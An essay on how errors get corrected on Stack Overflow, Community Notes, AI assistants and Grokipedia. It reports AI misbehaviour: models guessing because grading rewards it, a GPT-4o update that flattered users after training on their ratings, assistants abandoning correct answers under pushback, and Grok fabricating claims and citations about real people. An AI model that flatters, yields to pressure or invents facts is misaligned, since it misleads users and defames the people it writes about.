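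A change to the site in August 2009 makes it possible to check whether answers at the top get more votes simply because they are better. Until then, the site listed the older of two tied answers first, and afterwards it put tied answers in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019) compared votes before and after the change. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win the vote when it always came first than when the order was random.

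They also paid people online to choose the most correct answer to real questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Some participants saw made-up scores beside the answers, which were sorted by those scores. With eight answers, the top four got 68% of the choices, although the order was random. Once the researchers allowed for position, the fake scores had no significant effect. For questions with two answers, the split between first and second place was almost the same as on the real sites, where the order is supposed to reflect quality.

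Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reach a similar conclusion about position using instrumental variables. This method looks for something, called an instrument, that changes, say, an answer's position but can affect its votes in no other way. Compared with ordinary regression, the estimated effect was up to 1.9 times larger for initial position, about half as large for initial votes, and about twice as large for gold badges, which mark an experienced author. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues had found that an author's reputation score made little difference, so badges may impress voters more than points do. The estimates depend on the assumption that the instrument affects votes in no other way, which nobody can test directly.

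On these sites, then, copying other people's votes seems to be a smaller problem than reading from the top and stopping early. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman suggest that a site could hide the scores at first and shuffle the answers for each visitor, then sort them once enough people have voted. Early visitors would see an unsorted page, but later visitors would see a better-sorted one.

### Code that runs and code that is safe

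Even independent voters can reward only what they can judge. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related Java code. They labelled each answer by fixed criteria, such as whether it used encryption that attackers can break, and found 644 (45%) insecure.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
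|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | about 18,700 | about 36,500 |
| Accepted by the asker | 297 | 239 |

Voters probably don't prefer insecure code, even though insecure answers had a higher average score. The difference in scores was far from significant when the researchers compared ranks instead of averages (p = 0.97), so a few very popular insecure answers must have pulled the average up. The same kind of comparison showed a significant but tiny difference in views.

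The votes seem uninformative. Of the 536 accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample, so picking an accepted answer was no safer than picking one at random. Answers from users with high reputation were a little safer. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom Stack Overflow calls "trusted users", wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure.

The worst category was code for secure internet connections, where 355 of 505 answers (70%) were insecure. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and a program that can't verify the certificate refuses to connect and reports an error. The proper solution is to set up a valid certificate and write code that checks it. A much shorter solution is to make the program accept every certificate. This removes the error, so the programmer upvotes the answer. An attacker can now impersonate the website,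 but the programmer sees no sign of this, and the eventual victim may be a customer who doesn't use Stack Overflow.

Votes on a code answer measure, perhaps very well, whether the code solved the voter's immediate problem. In Condorcet's terms, the voters are competent and fairly independent, since each tried the code on their own computer, but they are not judging whether the answer is correct.

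Comments didn't make up for this. The researchers looked at 32 answers containing near-identical code that accepts every certificate. Askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned people not to use the code in a real product, and six had a comment about the danger. The other 25 had no warning.

Age explains part of the problem. Some answers were reasonable when posted and became insecure when researchers broke the method they used. These answers also had more time to collect votes. The sample isn't typical, because the study's researchers picked code that appeared in more than one place, and people view such code more often than other code.

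### Where votes track expert judgment

Crowds do much better when ordinary people can check the claim. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) review several experiments on news. In one, accuracy ratings from small groups of paid online workers, balanced between political parties, predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. In another, a large enough panel of informed workers outperformed three expert journalists. But in a third, even well-informed workers with help from algorithms did worse than professionals.

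Voters can check a news headline fairly easily. Someone who has never heard of the story can search for it, and a fabricated story usually has no other source. But checking whether an encryption method is safe requires some knowledge of cryptography.

Votes can also work on a hard subject if the voters are experts. Dev and colleagues cite a study of MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, in which the perceived quality of people's contributions correlated with their professional reputation outside the site. This could partly be the badge effect again, because mathematicians recognise famous names. But a proof is also unusually easy for other mathematicians to check.

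Reddit is at the other extreme, because anyone with an account can vote on almost anything. Dev and colleagues describe research in which most users voted on articles without reading them. In another experiment, people chose between pairs of images without seeing their Reddit scores, and the scores were poor predictors of their choices. If votes don't reliably show which image people prefer, they are unlikely to show which factual answer is correct.

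### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, X's system of user-rated corrections, began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group with the same politics could get a note past that threshold by all rating it helpful. The company's researchers replaced the rule with a formula that scores a note higher when raters agree across political or other divides.

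Wojcik and colleagues set out the formula, which predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater term is higher for generous raters. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's score is the note term, which is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

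The software works out which side each rater is on from the ratings alone. It adjusts all the numbers until its predictions come as close as possible to the ratings people gave. If two groups of raters regularly disagree, it gives them viewpoints with opposite signs.

Suppose camp A has a viewpoint of +1, camp B has a viewpoint of −1, the overall mean is 0.3 and all rater terms are zero. Ninety people from A and ten from B rate two notes.

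| | Partisan note | Balanced note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 81 of 90 (0.9) | 72 of 90 (0.8) |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 1 of 10 (0.1) | 8 of 10 (0.8) |
| Share of all ratings | 82% | 80% |
| Note viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.2 | 0.5 |

By a simple count, the partisan note wins. To find its note term, take one equation for each camp:

- Camp A: 0.9 = 0.3 + note term + note viewpoint
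- Camp B: 0.1 = 0.3 + note term − note viewpoint

Adding the equations gives 1.0 = 0.6 + 2 × note term, so the note term is 0.2. The same steps give 0.5 for the balanced note. A note needs at least 0.40 to appear, so only the balanced note appears. Camp A sent nine times as many raters, but that makes no difference here. If another thousand people from A copied their friends and 90% of them approved of the partisan note, its note term would still be 0.2.

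The real calculation is more cautious because it also penalises large numbers, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as viewpoints. The software therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint first. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero. The balanced note would need about 36 ratings like the ones it already has to reach 0.40. This protects readers from a note that three people happened to like, but it also means they wait longer for notes to appear.

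To discourage herding, the original design counted only raters whose early ratings had matched notes' eventual labels at least 66% of the time. Twitter published the ratings data after a 48-hour delay, so raters could not easily build a good record by copying others. But a rater who was often right when both camps were wrong would eventually lose their vote.

The formula, like a show of hands, can't detect truth. A note repeating a myth could pass if both camps believe it, and an accurate note could fail because it offends one camp. The formula relies on the assumption that people with different politics make different mistakes, which is weaker than Condorcet's requirement of full independence and probably more realistic.

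### How well the notes work

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users. Those who saw notes chosen by the new type of formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The 41% is probably too high, because the company used this survey to choose among several formulas, and the one that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. In a later survey, the effect was 26%. Republicans found the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, while the difference for Democrats was three points.

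The published notes seem to be accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct, and another in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Volunteers chose which notes to write, and often wrote about claims that reliable sources had already addressed, so these results may not carry over to breaking news.

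Coverage is much worse. X published 91,670, or 10.7%, of the 857,256 notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. *Better with Experience* (2026) found almost the same share, 10.1%, for health notes. Most of the others never got enough ratings to be accepted or rejected. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that this happened to 87.9% of health notes.

Notes are also slow. In the same study, the median wait for someone to write the first health note was 10.4 hours, and the verdict took another 7.2. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours between a post and its published note across all subjects. By the time a note appears, the post has typically already received about 80% of its likes, shares and replies, so a note that halved the rest would reduce the total by only about a tenth.

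*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared as more ratings came in. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, and notes on science and the economy were less likely to. Some of these removals may have been justified, since a system that never withdrew notes could not correct its own errors.

Other notes may lose their status because of a coordinated campaign. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which claimed without credible evidence that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine. A note refuting this gained "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The formula is good at discounting praise from only one camp, but one camp can still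 block a note by rating it unhelpful, because a note needs support from both camps to pass. Simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they target.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings from both camps are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of X's data, this would have added 35,945 notes. Among users whom X had picked at random to rate notes, 85.8% of ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's own system published. So X could probably publish many more notes without lowering its standards much. But the proposal would also make publication easier to manipulate. Five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from 4.0%.

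The single viewpoint scale may also work poorly in other countries. Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States and asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, where else to introduce it. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that one scale can't describe a country divided by religion, language and caste at once. Two rival parties from the same ethnic majority might agree on a misleading note about a minority, and the formula would count this as agreement between opponents.

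### Separate votes for quality and agreement

An upvote on most forums can mean that a comment is true, useful, funny or on the voter's side of an argument. LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI researchers, lets readers vote on each comment in two ways. One vote is for overall quality and affects the comment's position and its author's reputation. The other records only whether the reader agrees.

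Suppose someone on LessWrong argues that the Kelder Bridge opened in 1931 and posts a scan of an old newspaper. Twelve readers think the scan is worth seeing but believe the newspaper got the date wrong. They can give the comment +12 for quality and −12 for agreement. The comment then stays near the top, where someone may be able to explain the discrepancy, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for the accepted view. With only one kind of vote, the twelve would have to either promote a claim they think is false or make useful evidence harder to find.

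Separate votes don't make voters more competent or independent. Readers can see both totals, so they can follow the crowd on both, and LessWrong doesn't check whether the people who vote "agree" on a comment usually disagree with each other. Stack Overflow could likewise ask voters whether an answer worked and whether it was safe, but most of the programmers who had just got rid of a certificate error could say only whether it worked.

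## How mistakes by AI assistants and in Grokipedia get repaired

Forum users can vote a wrong answer down the page, and Wikipedia editors can delete a false sentence. Other readers can't correct an AI assistant's mistake in these ways because they never see the answer. Any repair has to come from the user, the documents the assistant finds, or the company that built the model.

### How often models are wrong

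A tester can make a model's error rate almost anything by choosing easier or harder questions. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, let the model choose the subjects instead. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It then wrote articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on, until there were about a million articles. The model couldn't search for anything, so every statement came from its weights.

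Another model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. In a random sample, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%.

A companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMPEDIA* (2026), breaks the results down by how many links separated a subject from Vannevar Bush.

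| Subjects | Supported | Contradicted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link away | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| Six links away | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Not on Wikipedia, checked against other websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's main failing is "silence, not error". That seems too generous, because if the model invents a birthday for an obscure engineer and no source gives the real one, the claim counts as unsettled, not false. The share of false claims in the random sample could therefore in principle be anything from 1.2% to 31.7%, and the table can't show whether it rises for more obscure subjects.

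Even the 1.2% depends on the model that checked the claims. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on the Wikipedia evidence and mostly agreed with them, but a check that small can't rule out a few missed errors. If one in 50 "supported" claims were false, the share of false claims would more than double.

### Why models guess

A model could avoid many of these errors by saying that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models often guess instead.

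The first concerns facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because the same rules and words recur, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has little basis for telling a real date from a plausible one. Under the paper's assumptions, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first round of training.

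The second reason is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

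The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving the right opening year for the Kelder Bridge. Under ordinary grading, an answer earns 0.7 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average, and the model scores higher by abstaining.

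OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a deliberately hard set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never abstained. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking that counted only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Better grading prevents some errors, which is usually easier than repairing them. But it works only if the model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that is 99% confident in a wrong year, such as "1931", will pass almost any confidence threshold for answering and give that year.

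### Who benefits from a repair

| Route | Who gets the better answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The user objects in the chat | That user, usually only in that conversation | Seconds |
| The user presses the feedback button | Possibly everyone, if the company acts on it | The user has no way to know |
| Retrieval finds a corrected page | Anyone whose question leads the assistant to that page | As long as the page's editors take, plus any delay in the search index |
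| The company retrains or replaces the model | Everyone who asks from then on | Usually weeks or months |

Objecting to an assistant's mistake is by far the fastest way to get it corrected, but the next user can't see the objection. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, which may save that user from objecting twice but doesn't help anyone else.

The feedback button could reach more people, but the company learns from a thumbs-down only that somebody disliked an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training that drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. A company can repair a model for everyone that quickly if it has a better version to go back to. But the ratings had helped cause the problem,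 since people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI later explained that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

Changing a single fact inside a model is hard because other facts that depend on it should change too. If the Kelder Bridge's opening year changes from 1931 to 1913, the model should also stop putting its twentieth anniversary in 1951. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that replace one fact with another by altering a model's weights. Across 5,000 edits, the methods often failed to update the dependent facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models tested were much weaker than today's, but the result is a reason to prefer retrieval for repairing individual facts, because retrieval also puts the fact in the prompt when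 somebody asks.

### Right and wrong objections

An objection in a chat repairs an error only if the user is right. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment from a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026. The researchers got correct answers about the climate from 15 models and then kept disagreeing with them. Every model eventually adopted an incorrect view. The models may not have changed every answer, though, and most users would give up sooner than the researchers did.

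Good objections can also lead models to correct their answers. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers by assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to questions about mathematics and medicine. The assistants changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. Objecting may help ordinary users less, because the researchers knew the answers and could push towards the truth whenever the model was wrong, while a user who misremembers the date of a bridge will push towards an error.

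An assistant changing its answer after an objection is only weak evidence that the objection was correct. A user who doubts the date 1931 would probably learn more by asking where it came from, without suggesting another year. Bot Mutiny also recommends opening the source that supports the answer.

### The same question on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested what assistants do when nobody objects. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. The first set of results covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team compared the answers with its own and assessed them on five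 criteria:

- factuality, or whether the claims were accurate and represented the evidence properly
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and the difference between fact and opinion
- timeliness, including whether the model recognised that its information might be old
- consistency, both over time and when the team phrased a question differently
- civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information about democratic questions

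The models answered many of the questions reliably. None repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects, which a careless summary of the internet would pick up. They did worse on facts that had changed, and some presented an old figure or policy as current. Others gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

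An AI assistant can give a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday without the error being repaired. If the software picked a different token by chance, the error could return on Tuesday. Full Fact had to ask the same questions for ten weeks to learn how stable the answers were. Someone who asked only on Sunday got the wrong answer and had no sign that it would change.

Retrieval should also prevent outdated answers, because the current rules are usually on a government website. Some models still gave old rules, which suggests that they didn't search, found an old page, or didn't account for its date.

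In a separate test, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published its fact checks. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. Before a fact check is published, an assistant may have little information except the false claim. Even after publication, it still has to search for the correction, find it among many copies of the claim, and treat it as true.

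The fact checks may still have helped. If eight answers in ten were wrong beforehand and three in ten afterwards, models would still have given misinformation both times. The test does show that publishing a correction, even one written by professionals, isn't enough to repair assistants' answers.

### Asking a second model

A user who doubts one assistant can easily ask another. By the jury theorem, this would be a good check if the two models erred independently, but they don't.

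Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying because users who want a reliable second opinion will naturally choose another of the best models.

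Suppose two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time, that when one is wrong the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Out of 100 questions, they would both give the right answer to 85, the same wrong answer to three, and different answers to 12. An answer they agree on therefore has about a 3.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for one assistant alone. The second opinion is well worth having, but if the two erred independently and chose among three wrong options at random, the chance would be about 0.4%.

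Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement because it shows the user which 12 questions to look up. Most users won't find out about the three errors that both models made, and these are also the errors a third model is most likely to repeat.

The value of asking the same model to check its own answer is harder to judge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The 14 models often corrected an error that seemed to come from the user but missed the same one in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently find many of these mistakes but needed a prompt to do so, much as a bot's notice often prompts Wikipedia's editors to deal with a retracted paper. Because the errors were planted, the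 models could usually produce the right answer, whereas a prompt to check again can't supply a date that a model never learned.

A second model is more useful as a checker if it consults different evidence from the first. Saeed and Razniewski's checker was smaller than the model that wrote the claims and came from the same company, but it compared the claims with Wikipedia instead of relying on its own memory. Two assistants with retrieval may both have used the same bad page. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a count of about 356,000 references to Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million references to Wikipedia. An assistant that checks a claim by searching the web may therefore find another model's version of it.

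### An encyclopedia without editors

Grokipedia began in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes the articles and decides whether to accept readers' corrections. Unlike a chat, a Grokipedia article is public, so any reader can find an error and later readers can benefit from the correction. Grokipedia is therefore a test of whether making articles public is enough to get errors corrected when a model replaces the people who argue over them.

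Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared an early version of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. Allowing for other differences, a Wikipedia article with very many readers had an 83% chance of appearing on Grokipedia, compared with 0.5% for one with few readers. Grok was more likely to copy the most popular articles word for word, and more likely to rewrite articles with many references or many recent reverts, where Wikipedia's editors had been disagreeing.

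A copied article keeps whatever errors Wikipedia had on the day of the copy, even if Wikipedia's editors later fix them. When a model rewrites an article on a disputed subject, it can easily remove a qualification that editors may have spent weeks negotiating. However, Hadad and colleagues found that the main people and events, and the relations between them, stayed largely the same in both versions. The differences were mostly in selection and tone, with more language of conflict on some subjects.

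The sources changed more. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* counted 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to websites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or worse. That is 6.0% of all Grokipedia's citations, twice the share on the English Wikipedia. DiResta reports that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cited a "generally unreliable" source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% cited a website that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

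Wikipedia's own editors made these ratings, so Wikipedia was likely to do better on them, and Musk created Grokipedia partly because he thinks those editors are biased. But Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times, and it is hard to think of a good reason for an encyclopedia to rely on that site.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) sorted sources by type instead of using the ratings. It covered 1,000 pairs of articles, collected in September 2026, with nearly 600,000 citations. Grokipedia used proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia, and more material from think tanks, campaigning organisations and ordinary internet users. An earlier study had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites than among Wikipedia's. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier study looked only at those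 top 100 lists and Grokipedia has changed since then. Neither study checked whether the sources supported the text, and campaigning organisations can be accurate on points of fact.

Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia's articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects with articles they had GPT-5 mini write from memory. GPT-5 mini's articles were more factual, although their wording was only about half as similar to Wikipedia's. Copying a good source and adding to it can evidently produce a worse article than a fairly small model can write unaided.

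### Persuading Grok

A reader can suggest a correction to Grokipedia by highlighting a passage, filling in a form and giving a source. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion, and its reasons appear in the article's public log. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes.

*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a repair. Charlie Savage, a New York Times journalist, found that Grokipedia's article about him described controversies that had never happened and cited articles that didn't exist. He listed the fabrications in a blog post. A volunteer using the name Virginia Belmont, who had already suggested more than 100 edits to Grokipedia, asked Grok to read the post and correct the article.

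Grok refused on the grounds that the request was too vague and that the only evidence was a blog post by the subject of the article, who had a motive to remove criticism. Savage concedes that this is a reasonable general policy, but it required him to prove a negative. A reader can correct an encyclopedia's date for the attack on Pearl Harbor by citing any history book, but none mentions that an imaginary article was never published.

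Savage eventually found a way to disprove one of the claims. According to Grokipedia, he had published an article on 30 July 2020 that quoted selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. But the agreement didn't exist until 19 August. Belmont tried again, asking about this claim alone and adding a link to a Justice Department press release. Grok deleted the claim and accepted as reliable evidence the blog post it had earlier rejected as self-published and possibly biased. Savage then made further requests himself and got most of the other false claims fixed or removed.

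Wikipedia handles this case better because its rules put the burden of proof on the editor who wants to include a claim, so anyone could have removed the passage once they saw that its sources didn't exist. On Grokipedia, the burden fell on the person trying to remove the invented text. Savage could meet it because he is an investigative journalist and one of the fabrications happened to contain an impossible date.

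Grok itself made more than three-quarters of the suggested edits to Grokipedia by early 2026, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. In one case it proposed adding a quarrel between the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a television host, then rejected the addition as too trivial for an encyclopedia.

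That is sensible editing, but it concerns taste. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer is likely to miss an error like this because it can be misled in the same way.

### Five months without repairs

On 24 April 2026 Grokipedia stopped making decisions on readers' suggestions. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been in review for more than six weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics. To test this, they suggested adding that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had sold shares to the public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same thing, and all the requests were still pending.

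They then collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decision from the previous three months. They compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April, and none of the text had changed. Before the stoppage, Grok had approved 76.5% of the suggestions labelled as factual. Readers had therefore got used to seeing their corrections appear, though the approved suggestions weren't necessarily correct.

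By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. New ones had arrived at an average of 216 a week, which would account for only about 3,000 since April. If the two figures cover the same pages, around 10,000 were already waiting when the reviews stopped. The three-minute median would then have been as misleading as Wikipedia's two-hour one, because it left out unanswered suggestions.

Grokipedia had given no public explanation. A frequent contributor reported that someone at xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end. Wikipedia is very unlikely to stop this way by accident, because its many editors don't all depend on the same piece of software. They kept working when ClueBot NG broke down in 2011. On Grokipedia, 13 people made 42.6% of all human suggestions, but they couldn't change articles themselves.

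The public log was unreliable too. In March, Grokipedia apparently rewrote a large number of articles at once. Each suggestion refers to a particular passage, and when the passage changed, the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from its first week. Nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the requested changes. A reader checking the log to see whether anyone had challenged a sentence could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

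The reviews resumed in late September, after a pause of about five months. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported that a new version followed on 1 October, with a redesigned page for following edits as they happen. Readers can correct Grokipedia again, but any error on the site in late April stayed there until at least the autumn.

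### What Wikipedia could learn

A month after the restart, Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking website PolitiFact, read Grokipedia's two articles about him, both labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, describes one that merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, and credited him with 19 years in the minor leagues and a short spell managing the Chicago White Sox. The other article was about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words.

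Only seven of the 32 errors were pure inventions, such as an award from a college that never gave Bill Adair one. A program could at least flag these, because an invented detail has no source. But when a model attaches a real detail to the wrong person, the footnote leads to a genuine page, so a reader has to know that there are two Bill Adairs to notice the error.

Wikipedia's article about Adair is 700 words long, and he found no errors in it. But he thinks it gives too much space to trivial events and too little to more important ones, and includes no criticism of his work. He hasn't tried to improve it because of Wikipedia's rule against editing one's own biography. Grokipedia lets people request changes to their own articles, which is how Savage got his corrected.

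Adair argues that Wikipedia could still learn from Grokipedia. Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and it can add missing context or a missing point of view to an article. Wikipedia's editors are overworked, and Adair thinks AI could do some of this searching for them.

Grokipedia may have helped Wikipedia by accident. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which those with a Grokipedia counterpart later gained more readers and more human edits. Editing increased more where the two versions differed more. Some editors may have been comparing the articles, although Grokipedia tended to cover popular and disputed subjects, which attract edits anyway.

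Adair's suggestion would work best if the model only proposed material and people checked it. About half the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues' AI system flagged in Wikipedia were real, and an editor could work through a list like that in an afternoon. Checking a 5,600-word article for 32 errors, most of them plausible and some properly footnoted, would probably take longer than writing a good article.

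## Whether readers notice that an answer is wrong

Bill Adair could count 32 errors in his Grokipedia biography because he knew the facts of his own life. Most people look something up because they don't know it, so they will notice a false statement only if it clashes with something they already believe or if they check it. Wikipedia offers footnotes, an edit history and a talk page for checking, and many assistants offer links, but these help a reader directly only if the reader opens them.

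### Footnotes

Very few Wikipedia readers open the sources. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) tracked how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in 2019. On pages with linked references, readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. Computer users hovered over a footnote number, which displays the reference, in about 1.4% of views. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% got no clicks that month.

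Even these figures probably overstate how often people check a claim. Readers clicked references more often in short and low-quality articles, and when an article grew substantially, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly open references to find information the article lacks. References about births, deaths and marriages were especially popular, which looks more like curiosity than doubt. If 10,000 people read the article on the Kelder Bridge, about 29 would open a reference. If the article had 20 equally popular references, only one or two people would open the one cited for the opening date.

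Readers can also check a claim without clicking a footnote, for example by searching for it elsewhere. The researchers left out everyone who edited Wikipedia during the study because they wanted to measure readers, so the 0.29% figure excludes the people most likely to check a footnote and correct the article.

### Edit histories

Footnotes are on the page, but readers have to look for the edit history and the talk page, and there seem to be no good public figures on how many do. Those who open the history may not learn much from it. *WIKISTAR* (Ehrlich, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 18,000 edits to sections of the article on artificial intelligence, most of them routine changes such as rephrasing and formatting.

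The WikiSTAR system uses a language model to find the edits that changed an article's scientific content. It sorts them into ten types, such as new information or a change of narrative, and charts when and where each type occurred. A user can click on a busy period to get a summary, then open the edits behind it. A Wikipedia editor, a journalist and a historian of science each tried it for 15 minutes. All three strongly agreed that it would let them do research that had not been practical before.

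This is encouraging for historians, but the study didn't test whether ordinary readers would use the tool, find errors with it, or change how much they trust the article. The labels can also be wrong. The model was good at detecting new references but much worse at detecting changes of narrative, which human annotators also found harder to agree on.

In *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?* (2008), Aniket Kittur, Bongwon Suh and Ed Chi gave readers a visual summary of an article's stability and its editors' behaviour, which significantly changed how much they trusted the article. Such a change helps only if readers come to trust accurate articles more or inaccurate ones less. A made-up inventor of the toaster stayed on Wikipedia for over a decade, and a display that treated stability as a sign of reliability could easily have made that article look more reliable.

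### Links in AI answers

People rarely open the sources of AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their searches. On results pages with a summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

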